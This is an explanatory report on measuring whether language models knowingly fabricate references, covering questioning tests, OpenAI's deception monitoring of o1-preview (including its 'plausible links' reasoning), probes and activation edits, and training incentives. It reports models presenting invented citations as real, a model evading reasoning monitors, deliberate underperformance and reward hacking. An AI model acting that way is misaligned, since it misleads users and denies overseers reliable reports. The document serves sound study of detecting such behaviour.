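Most requests for references have many acceptable answers, so this check needs a narrower question. A tester could describe one paper by its method and main finding, and ask for its reference six times. If all six answers are right, the tester could then ask for the same paper as one item in a long list, or after several invented references. If the model fabricated the reference this time, it would be making an error even though it had the correct information.

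A fabricated citation might not be misrepresentation, because the model may have had no information indicating that the citation was false. The neutral questions have to provide evidence of whether it did.

### Estimating what a model could know

Questioning works only if the tester can tell whether a model rejects a paper because it is invented or because it is unfamiliar. A model that rejects invented papers on a neglected disease may also reject real ones. The real papers used as controls therefore need to be about as obscure as the invented ones.

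The topic gives a first estimate. Linardon and colleagues had found GPT-4o inventing references more often on a little-studied disorder than on depression. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested this relationship on a larger scale, with 38 models and 24 topics. Some topics had millions of scholarly works and others fewer than 50. They scored how closely each reference matched a real record, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted

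quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters in the model, S the number of works on the topic, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The Greek letters α, β and γ are constants estimated from the data.

In the middle of the curve, a topic with ten times as many works raised the quality score by about 0.08. A model ten times larger raised it by about 0.22 in three of the four model families. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models in the main analysis. This makes the topic a useful but rough control, since 40% of the variation has other causes.

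Citation counts allow a finer estimate for individual papers. Niimi's fitted curve for GPT-4.1 estimates how closely the generated record resembles the true one, rescaled so that the worst match in the data is 0 and the best is 1. It gives 0.24 for a paper with 10 citations, 0.50 at about 90 and 0.78 at 1,000. These values are not probabilities of recall.

An invented paper has no citation count, so the tester has to look at the real papers the model could have cited instead. Suppose a topic has a dozen papers with more than 1,250 citations each, the level at which GPT-4.1's recall became nearly verbatim. If the model invents a reference on that topic, ignorance of suitable papers is a weak explanation. Ignorance is a more likely explanation when every paper on a topic has fewer than 90 citations. The tester should first check that these thresholds hold for the model under test by asking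 it for a few of the real papers.

The real works used as controls in the follow-up questions should include papers with few citations, and some as recent as the dates given in the invented references. The references a model recalls correctly are mostly to famous papers, which it will seldom reject as fake. Using only those as controls makes the rate of false rejections look too low and the model's ability to tell real references from invented ones look too good.

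### Questions the model cannot answer

A tester can remove something that the answer depends on instead of estimating what a model has learned. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and asked the questions anyway. If a model still reports what a chart shows, it can't have read that from the chart.

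OpenAI classed a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The older model o3 responded deceptively to 87% of the questions with missing images, while GPT-5's reasoning version did so for 9%. When OpenAI broke the browsing tools that a task required, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5 in training for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks, so the improvement may not carry over to invented references, where nothing is visibly missing.

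The input certainly contained no image, but it is less certain that the model registered the absence. Şenol and colleagues tested this more carefully by replacing one value in short documents with a redaction mark and asking each model about the missing value. They later restored the value in a subset of the documents and asked again. In 95.8% of 3,624 pairs, the models declined to answer when the value was missing and answered correctly when it was present. This contrast rules out a general habit of declining and shows that the models responded to the gap.

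The same benchmark contains 750 questions about people, places, works and other things that the researchers made up. The models' scores on these questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, where 1 is best. The benchmark had no matching set of questions about real but obscure things, so a high score might reflect either recognizing that something is made up or a tendency to decline whenever a name is unfamiliar.

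Doing well on redacted documents doesn't predict doing well on invented entities. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of 14 models on the redacted documents but tenth on the invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the documents and first on the entities. The correlation between the two is uncertain with so few models, but anyone who wants to know how a model handles references should test it on them directly.

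One test is to give the model an article with one entry in its reference list blacked out and ask which work the entry cites. The control is the same article with the entry restored. A second test is to give the model a search tool that returns only errors and ask for references it has checked. If it claims to have found them in a search, the claim is false whether or not the works exist, and the error messages showing that the search failed are in its input.

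Testers should be careful about asking for confidence as a number. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report 0 if they had given no substantive answer. Depending on the model, they did so on 6.9% to 79.6% of the questions they declined. Some models often reported 0.95 or more after declining, apparently as their confidence in the decision to decline. A tester could easily misread a high number attached to "I can't confirm this reference" as confidence that the reference is real.

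### A worked estimate

The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. A model supplies 100 references without any warning. A search finds that 40 are fabricated and 60 are real. When asked neutrally in new sessions whether each reference is real, the model answers no for 30 of the 40 fabricated references and 12 of the 60 real ones.

It would be wrong to conclude that the model recognised 30 inventions. It also disowned 20% of the real works, and it presumably rejects some inventions for the same bad reasons. Let d be the share of inventions it disowns (0.75), q the share of real works it disowns (0.20), and r the share of inventions it can actually recognise. Assume that the model disowns every invention it recognises, and disowns the unrecognised ones at the same rate as real works. Then

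d = r + (1 − r)q,

and solving for r gives

r = (d − q)/(1 − q) = (0.75 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.69.

About 69% of the inventions, or 27.5 of the 40, were recognisable. The model disowned those and another 2.5 by luck. Because the samples are so small, the 95% interval for r, the recognisable share, runs from about 52% to 86%.

The invented rates are realistic. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged 76.7% of the faulty references and 22.8% of the real ones, which gives an r of 0.70. The correction also gives different values for the two models with nearly equal raw scores, about 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures are for faults made by people and other models, so they can't replace a test of a model's own references.

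The result depends on which real works are used. If the 60 in the example were mostly famous papers and the model would reject half of the more obscure ones, using obscure papers instead would lower r from 0.69 to (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.50. If q were 0.76, the rate at which GPT-5.1 rejected papers from 2024 and 2025, the estimate would fall to zero, because the model would be rejecting invented works no more often than comparable real ones.

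Even a sound estimate of r is only an upper bound on misrepresentation. It counts every invented reference that the model can recognise as invented when shown the finished reference and asked. Some of these may have become recognisable only after the title was complete, or only through agreement across several sessions, so the model may not have used this information when it presented the reference. An invention counts as misrepresentation only if the model had the information at that point, and the follow-up questions can't identify those cases.

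The bound also depends on truthful answers to the follow-up. The calculation would count a model as ignorant if it knowingly presented an invention as real and then defended it under neutral questioning. If the model in the example admitted to only 90% of the inventions it recognised, r would be (0.75 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.79. Questioning the model in a new session removes one reason to defend the reference, because it has no earlier answer to stay consistent with, but doesn't guarantee a truthful reply.

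## Evidence from a model's reasoning and internal activations

A model's reasoning text and activations provide evidence from closer to the moment it writes a reference than its answers to later questions do, but it is easy to read too much into both. The reasoning text comes before the answer and sometimes shows what information the model had about its sources at that point. Activations exist at every step, even when the reasoning text doesn't mention sources.

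### OpenAI's monitoring of o1-preview

OpenAI tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, for deception and described the test in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release (OpenAI, September 2024). It ran the model on about 100,000 synthetic prompts made to resemble ChatGPT conversations, then had another model, GPT-4o, check each reasoning text and answer. Deception meant knowingly giving the user incorrect information, or omitting something crucial so that the user might form a false belief.

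| Category | Responses | % of all 102,443 |
|---|---|---|
| "Intentional" hallucination | 389 | 0.38 |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 | 0.18 |
| Overconfident answer | 18 | 0.02 |
| Other | 221 | 0.22 |
| All flagged responses | 811 | 0.79 |

OpenAI called a hallucination intentional if the reasoning text contained some evidence that the model knew its answer was wrong. Intentional hallucinations happened mostly when users asked for references to articles, websites or books, which the model couldn't look up without search.

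The 0.38% is a share of prompts of every kind, and OpenAI didn't report how many asked for references, so it isn't a fabrication rate. If 1% of the prompts did, and all 389 cases came from those, then 38% of requests for references led to an "intentional" invention. If 10% did, the figure would be 3.8%.

The monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive outputs, but we can't tell from that how many of the 811 flags were correct. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses, it would have raised about 8,000 flags, so its false-alarm rate on these prompts must have been much lower. But even a rate of 0.4% would account for half the flags. OpenAI's own sorting also suggests that about half the flags weren't clear cases of deception. It classed 183 flagged responses as unintentional and described the 221 "other" ones as relatively harmless, such as answers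 cut off by a length limit.

### The dispute over the brownie links

OpenAI published one example of an intentional hallucination. After a long conversation about brownie recipes, a user asked for more references. The model reasoned that it should provide "actual or plausible links", and then that it "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It answered with twelve references, starting with an "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" from the blog Sally's Baking Addiction, with a link and a summary. According to OpenAI, none of the twelve exists. The model didn't tell the user that it couldn't look anything up.

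OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor had caught no case of o1-preview deceiving a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request. Critics replied in online discussions that fake links don't satisfy a request for references, because users who ask for sources want real ones. They thought the model would say so if asked, and concluded that it had either skipped an obvious check or deceived the user by its own understanding of the request.

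Others doubted that the model had any information showing the links were false. A model can produce a correct web address without being able to open it, because it may have memorized the address in training. Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with many brownie recipes, and when one commenter asked GPT-4o about the link, it responded as if the link were genuine. This is weak evidence about o1-preview, because GPT-4o is a different model and models often treat plausible fabrications as real.

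Another suggestion was that the model couldn't stop once it had begun a link. Web addresses start with a familiar pattern and end in details that are hard to remember, and a model partway through one is more likely to guess the ending than to break off. This may explain why a particular address came out wrong, but not why the model planned to supply plausible links before starting the first one, or why it went on to write eleven more.

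The reasoning text might also be a rationalisation, written to fit an answer the model was going to give anyway. In that case the line about plausible links would describe the model's behaviour without causing it. Even then, the reasoning text was in the model's input when it wrote its answer, so the model had access to the statement that it couldn't retrieve addresses.

The example is therefore good evidence that the model had information that its links were unverified, and it presented them as real without a warning. That is misrepresentation, even if the model recalled some of the addresses correctly. The example is weaker evidence that the model had information that the Sally's link was invented, because "actual or plausible" covers both real and invented links. OpenAI cut the part of the reasoning about what the references should look like, so outside readers can't check whether the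 model assessed any individual link.

### Later monitoring

In December, OpenAI (2024) reported the same kind of test for the full version of o1. The monitor flagged 180 of 102,443 responses, and OpenAI classed 43 of these as intentional hallucinations, about a ninth of the earlier number. The hallucinations still came mainly from requests for references. In one example, a user who had been discussing detectors asked for papers, and the model cited "X-ray optics: Focusing and collimation techniques for synchrotron radiation" by Souza and Santos. OpenAI couldn't find the paper in a quick search.

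OpenAI wrote that the model's reasoning suggested it knew it could neither find references nor make them up. But the reasoning OpenAI published contains only a note about the topics and a statement that the model will provide references, so this example is less convincing than the brownie links.

The drop from 389 to 43 is also hard to interpret. Apart from errors by the monitor, the number of intentional hallucinations it can find is

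n × f × k × v,

where n is the number of requests for references, f the share that lead to an invention, k the share of those inventions for which the model has information that something is wrong, and v the share of those for which it writes that information down. A fall in f means fewer inventions, and a fall in k means less misrepresentation. A fall in v only makes misrepresentation harder to see. OpenAI had validated its monitor on outputs from o1-preview, not o1, so a change in how the model writes could have affected the count too.

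Later system cards cover conversations closer to real use.

| Model | Report | Responses monitored | Flagged as deceptive, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Synthetic prompts | 0.79 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Synthetic prompts | 0.17 |
| o3 | August 2025 | Conversations representative of real use | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | August 2025 | Conversations representative of real use | 2.1 |
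| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Traffic from pre-release tests | 1.6 |

The prompts and the definition of deception both changed between o1 and o3, so the jump doesn't show that deception became more common. The definition in the GPT-5 card covers only misrepresented reasoning or actions, so an invented reference that the model never reasoned about would not count as deceptive. OpenAI reported that, on an internal set of conversations, about 81% of the newer monitor's flags were correct and it caught about 84% of the deceptive responses.

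None of these later figures measures fabricated references alone. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists "fabricating facts or citations" as one of several kinds of deception included in the 1.6%. The monitors also detect when models avoid citing sources. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI noted that in many of these cases the model had no relevant source to cite, and omitting a citation is then better than inventing one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks a related behaviour that earlier research had found in GPT-5.1, called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

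### Whether reasoning text is still reliable

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model keeps writing down what matters. One threat is that models could learn to disguise their reasoning. OpenAI tests for this indirectly by telling models how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of reasoning texts 10,000 characters long. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning.

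Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had much more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In one test, simply telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, and it sometimes evaded a monitor that read only its reasoning. However, most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to, and Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's other tests.

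OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside text about something else. It inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. But inventing a reference is such a task, since models that write no reasoning text often invent references.

Reasoning text can also be wrong about what influences an answer. OpenAI examined cases of deliberate underperformance by GPT-5.2 that its monitor had missed. In some of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, but the hint still made it more likely to choose a wrong answer.

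An admission in the reasoning text is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose a model writes a line like the one about plausible links in 30% of the cases where it has information that a reference is unreliable, and in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. Finding the line multiplies the odds that the model had the information by 30, while not finding it multiplies them by about 0.71 (0.70/0.99). If the model becomes less forthcoming and writes the line in only 3% of the cases where it has the information, the line's absence barely changes the odds (0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98).

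Outside testers may have even less evidence, because ChatGPT shows users a summary instead of the full reasoning text. Tests that compare the answer with known facts about the task don't need the reasoning text. In one such test, similar to its earlier one with broken browsing tools, OpenAI counted the final answers that failed to acknowledge that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

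### Finding errors in activations

A model's activations at a given layer form a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and turns the total into an estimated probability:

p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is again the logistic function and the tester learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain something that goes with the label.

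In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Yuefei Chen and three colleagues at Rutgers University trained probes to detect errors in references. They first collected 108,000 references, 12,000 from each of nine open models, and checked each author list, title, year, venue and DOI separately. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them.

Every model got author names wrong more often than any other detail. In lists of 15 references, no model got the authors right more than 13.3% of the time, while the best rate for titles was 40.2%. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got every detail right in 8.0% of its references. Errors were least common in the first two references of a list and rose sharply at the third, which suggests that models start with the papers they recall most accurately.

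Chen's group then fed completed references back into Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with tags marking the start and end of each field, and recorded the activations at the words in each field. They trained a separate set of probes to detect errors in each field, such as title or authors, using different topics for training and testing. The probes worked well on the field they were trained on, with AUCs from 0.812 to 0.922. On other fields, their AUCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, close to guessing.

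If the model had a single internal signal for invented references, a probe trained on titles should partly detect it in author names. The poor transfer is evidence against such a signal in this model, but doesn't rule it out. Names, years and title words produce very different activations, and a probe can rely on details specific to its own citation field while missing a weaker signal that all the fields share. Probes also transferred better between fields in Mistral-Small-24B, so the separation varies between models.

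The labels also limit the result, because each probe learned to recognise a wrong field, which may be only a metadata error in a reference to a real paper. The title probe comes closest to detecting fabricated references.

Another difficulty is that the probes read activations at the words of a finished reference, so they don't show that the same signal was present before the model chose those words.

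Some of the signal may also come from the wording. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64 (AUC 0.830), where the model has barely processed the input. The probe may have learned mainly that some years are wrong more often than others. Training a text-only classifier like Naser's on Chen's references would show how much the activations add beyond the text.

### Amplifying and suppressing neurons

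A probe can detect a signal but can't show whether the model uses it. To test that, Chen's group looked for neurons whose activity correlated with errors in one field of a citation. They selected 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs, from about 1.77 million candidates. They then had the model write new references while they multiplied the activity of those neurons by four or set it to zero. As a control, they set the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero.

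The table gives the percentage of correct entries in the field that each set of neurons was meant to affect.

| Field | No change | Amplified fourfold | Suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

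Amplifying the neurons made all five citation fields worse, which gives a p-value of 1/2⁵ ≈ 0.031, the lowest the test can produce with five fields. But the random control covered only suppression, so we don't know how much damage amplifying random neurons would have done. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced the share of correct author lists to zero and of correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general disruption than a specific effect on titles.

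Suppression is the more interesting result, because disruption alone should not improve anything. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* reports gains of 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors, while years and venues got worse and DOIs hardly changed. Each condition had only about 100 references. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the difference between two of them has a margin of error of about 11 points, so even the two gains could be due to chance. Using the same prompts in every condition may have made the comparison somewhat more precise.

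Even if a larger experiment confirmed that these neurons help cause errors, it wouldn't show that they carry information that a reference is false. For example, amplifying a neuron that makes the model more likely to fill a gap with a common surname would raise the error rate, even if the neuron carried no information that the surname was wrong.

### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a more direct link between a model's internal signals and whether it declines to answer. The paper examines features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are patterns of activation that respond to a recognisable concept. Some features favour declining and are active by default, while others respond to familiar people and things and suppress the tendency to decline. The model named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a made-up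 name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model gave Batkin a sport.

That experiment shows the features affect whether the model answers. But they respond to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model can recall a reference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that other people had written. The researchers think the model recognised Karpathy's name, and that this suppressed its tendency to decline even though it couldn't recall a suitable paper.

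The same mechanism could help explain composite references such as the nonexistent Schleider article, because features that respond to familiar names would make the model more likely to answer. A model with these features could also decline to answer a question about a real paper by an obscure researcher. The features would not indicate whether the work exists in either case.

### Correct answers that a model doesn't give

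Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for a different kind of information, the correct answer itself. They gave small open models short factual questions, such as where someone was born, and examined the activations just before the first word of each answer. A model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit. The correct one wins if

M = z_correct − z_rival

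is positive, where z is the logit and the rival is the strongest alternative.

To test whether the correct answer was present in earlier layers, they applied the model's final scoring step to its middle layers. They called the correct answer readable if it scored higher there than up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. Across the eight main models, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of the failures. When they used a trained probe instead of the scoring step, the range was 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels.

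In a good share of failures, the model's activations contained some information about the correct answer, but the model still chose another. The size of that share depends on the method used to measure it, and the three methods that Ruscio and Thompson tried agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that a model doesn't necessarily believe an answer just because the answer can be read from its activations.

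Next they changed the final activations to give the correct answer as much support as it typically had when the model succeeded. This corrected the first word or word fragment in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for random changes of the same size. The complete answer was correct in only 30% to 38% of failures, and the edit requires knowing the answer in advance. The result shows that more support would have been enough to change the first word, but it doesn't show what caused the original mistake.

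When Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures with similar values of M, the edit fixed the readable ones 7 to 16 percentage points less often, though in three of the eight models the difference could be chance. If a readable answer were one the model had almost given, the edit should have fixed readable failures more often.

Another experiment is better evidence that a model had stored a fact and failed to use it. The experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one wording but not in another. Copying activations from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, corrected the first word of the answer in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question.

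A tester could adapt this to references by asking, in several formats, who wrote a particular real paper. Open-ended requests are harder to test because many real papers would be acceptable, so there is no single correct answer to test for. A positive result would show only that the model had stored the right authors, not that it had information indicating that its answer was wrong.

Measurements like these are easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the study processed the final activations twice by mistake. For one model, the top-scoring word in the distorted data matched the word the model produced only 16% of the time. After correcting the error, Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their conclusion that models fall into two groups with different causes of failure. Checking first that the recorded activations reproduce the model's output can catch such errors.

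### From a readable signal to knowledge

A probe that can distinguish invented references from real ones may be detecting something that correlates with invention, most obviously rarity. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the model knows which references are invented.

Suppose a model supplies 100 references on a famous topic and invents 10 of them, then supplies 100 on an obscure topic and invents 60. A probe that detects only whether the topic is obscure has no information about any individual reference. Pick one invented and one real reference at random. The chance that the invented one is from the obscure topic and the real one from the famous topic is

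(60/70) × (90/130) ≈ 0.59.

In another 36% of pairs, both come from the same topic, so the probe ranks them correctly only half the time, which adds 0.18. The AUC is therefore 0.59 + 0.18 ≈ 0.77, even though it is 0.5 within either topic.

This effect could have occurred in Chen's data, because the share of correct titles ranged from nearly 0% on some topics to over 90% on others. Using different topics for training and testing stops a probe from relying on memorised topics, but it can still learn general signs of obscurity. A tester should therefore also report the AUC within each topic, again using obscure real papers as controls. If the AUC falls to about 0.5, the probe was detecting unfamiliarity.

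A model with an internal signal that it barely knows a topic has a reason to warn the user. If it instead presents a reference with full confidence, it could be misrepresenting how reliable the reference is, even without any sign that this particular title is false. It would be misrepresentation only if the model can use the signal when deciding how to answer, which a probe can't show.

Editing a model's activations can test whether an internal signal that a reference is invented affects what the model discloses. The tester would first look for a signal that distinguishes invented references from equally obscure real ones, using activations recorded after the model has written the title but before it adds the authors. The tester would then strengthen that signal while the model writes real references. If the model starts adding warnings or stops to say that it is unsure, the signal can affect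 disclosure. If only the co-authors change, the signal has more to do with how the model fills in details. If equally large random edits have the same effect, the effect can't be attributed to the signal.

Weakening the signal is just as important as strengthening it, because strengthening it doesn't show whether the signal affected the original answer. The tester would weaken it while the model writes references that it normally marks as doubtful. If the warnings disappear, they depended on the signal.

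A model may present an invented reference without a warning because the signal was too weak to trigger one or because the request overrode it. The tester can check which by returning to the comparison between demanding ten references and allowing fewer. If the signal is equally strong under both prompts, but the model warns the user only when it may give fewer, the demand has changed what the model discloses without changing the information it has. That would be much stronger evidence of misrepresentation than a high AUC.

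## How training and scoring affect guessing and declining

A model's willingness to guess comes partly from its training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then rewarding the answers they prefer (preference optimization and reinforcement learning).

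### What pretraining makes unavoidable

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated base model must invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors. A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

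The proof covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. Some true facts like these will be missing from the training text, and Kalai and Vempala use the facts that appear exactly once to estimate how many. Similarly, if a tenth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about a tenth. A similar share of a calibrated model's output must be statements that are absent from the training text. The model has no way to separate the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that share is invented.

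With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text,

H ≥ S − C − 300F/W − 7/√n.

- **H** is the share of the model's statements that are invented.
- **S** is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n.
- **C** is the model's miscalibration, from 0 (none) to 1.
- **F** is the number of true facts, and **W** the number of plausible false ones.
- **n** is the number of training documents, each of which states at most one fact.

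This version also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear only once, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every truth. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least about 19% of its statements (0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007).

For references, S should be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala point out that people publish work to publicize it, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on its author's CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. Except for very recent papers, few references would occur only once. The right-hand side of the formula is then zero or negative, so it sets no minimum, and invented references must have another cause.

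Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, since the model's parameters have to store much more than article titles. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, likewise suspect that a neural network stores references less reliably than a database of titles would. Their version of the theory allows for this by treating any language model as a classifier that calls a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. If that classifier misjudges a share e of an even mix of true and false statements, a calibrated model's error rate when generating statements is at least about 2e, provided that there are far more possible false statements than true ones. For example, a calibrated model that misjudged 10% of an even mix of real and fake references would invent at least about 20% of the references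 it generated.

Niimi's data fit this explanation. GPT-4.1's recall reached the middle of its range only at about 90 citations, so many of the records it got wrong had probably appeared several times in its training data. An ideal learner could memorize a record after seeing it once.

The theory doesn't necessarily apply to the finished assistant either, because post-training can make a model less calibrated. GPT-4 became less calibrated on a multiple-choice test after reinforcement learning. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise declined would never invent anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

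### When inventions appear during training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared copies of the same models saved at different stages of training. It tested three model series, at four stages each, on 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure real ones, and a third had no correct citation. A response counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation.

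On the questions about obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished ones. Much of this increase occurred because finished models gave citations more often. For example, the base version of OLMo-2 gave a citation in only 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for the finished version, so the base version's low fabrication rate doesn't mean that it was careful.

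Most of the rise had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Compared with a base model, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high at that stage and 17 times as high at both later stages. This counts against the idea that rewards teach models to invent references, because supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers rather than rewarding its own. The examples could still teach the model to fabricate if they nearly always supply what the user asked for.

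Naboulsi also found that asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate of post-trained models from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. The same request for citations lowered the rate in the three original base models, which mostly stopped citing. A fourth base model, added later, behaved like the post-trained ones, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

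These results would fit reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. In a further experiment, an automatic scorer given only surface features of the citations rated the finished model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%. A reward that counts citations without checking them would therefore favour models that fabricate more. But nobody had trained these models on that scorer, and Naboulsi notes that obedience could explain the results just as well. A model that does what the user asks and can't check its sources will fabricate some. Testing which explanation is right would require changing the reward during training.

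The fabrication rates themselves are rough. When Naboulsi labelled a sample by hand, the study's automatic judge had caught 78% of the fabrications.

Newer training doesn't always reduce fabrication. In Naser's audit, fabrication fell by 33.9% between two generations of OpenAI models but rose by 8.0% between two generations of Anthropic's.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

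Let p be the chance that a reference is real. A real reference earns 1 point, a fabricated one costs L points and declining earns 0. The expected score for giving the reference is

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if p > L/(1 + L).

Take a reference with a 40% chance of being real. Under right-or-wrong scoring, L is 0, so giving it earns 0.4 on average and declining earns nothing. With a penalty of 3, giving it earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4, and declining is better. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 3/4, or 75%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for that threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

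The same arithmetic applies to a list. Suppose a model could supply five references, with chances of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of being real. Right-or-wrong scoring favours giving all five, for an average of 2.9 real references and 2.1 fabricated ones. With a penalty of 3 for each fabricated reference, the best choice is to give only the first two, for an average of 1.7 real and 0.3 fabricated. On average, the user gets 1.8 fewer fabricated references but also loses 1.2 real ones.

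Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in the question, as some human exams do. In the 2026 paper, they tried this on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that doesn't test references. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

The table shows the safeguard's effect when the question didn't mention a penalty. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from two published scores, one for accuracy and one that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

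| Model | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Correct with safeguard, % | Wrong with safeguard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its correct answers by 7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

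Stating the penalty made the models decline more often, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A model told to give only references it is sure of may therefore still invent many.

The argument shows that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of any model's guessing those benchmarks caused. Naboulsi's results suggest that imitation also contributes to guessing.

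### Training models to decline

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the reward itself in *TruthRL*, though they tested general question-answering, not references. They gave the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above their average.

If a group of responses to a question contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, and the model learns nothing from the difference. The three-way reward scores declining between a wrong answer and a correct one, so declining is above this group's average and becomes more likely. If most of the group is correct, declining falls below the average and becomes less likely. The model can thus learn to decline on some questions and answer others.

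The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B without search, averaged over four sets of questions. The last column is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers given.

| Training | Wrong, % | Correct, % | Correct among answered, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 53.1 | 32.1 | 38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 24.8 | 25 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3 | 36.7 | 37 |
| R-Tuning | 33.5 | 19.9 | 37 |
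| Three-way reward | 20.5 | 31.0 | 60 |

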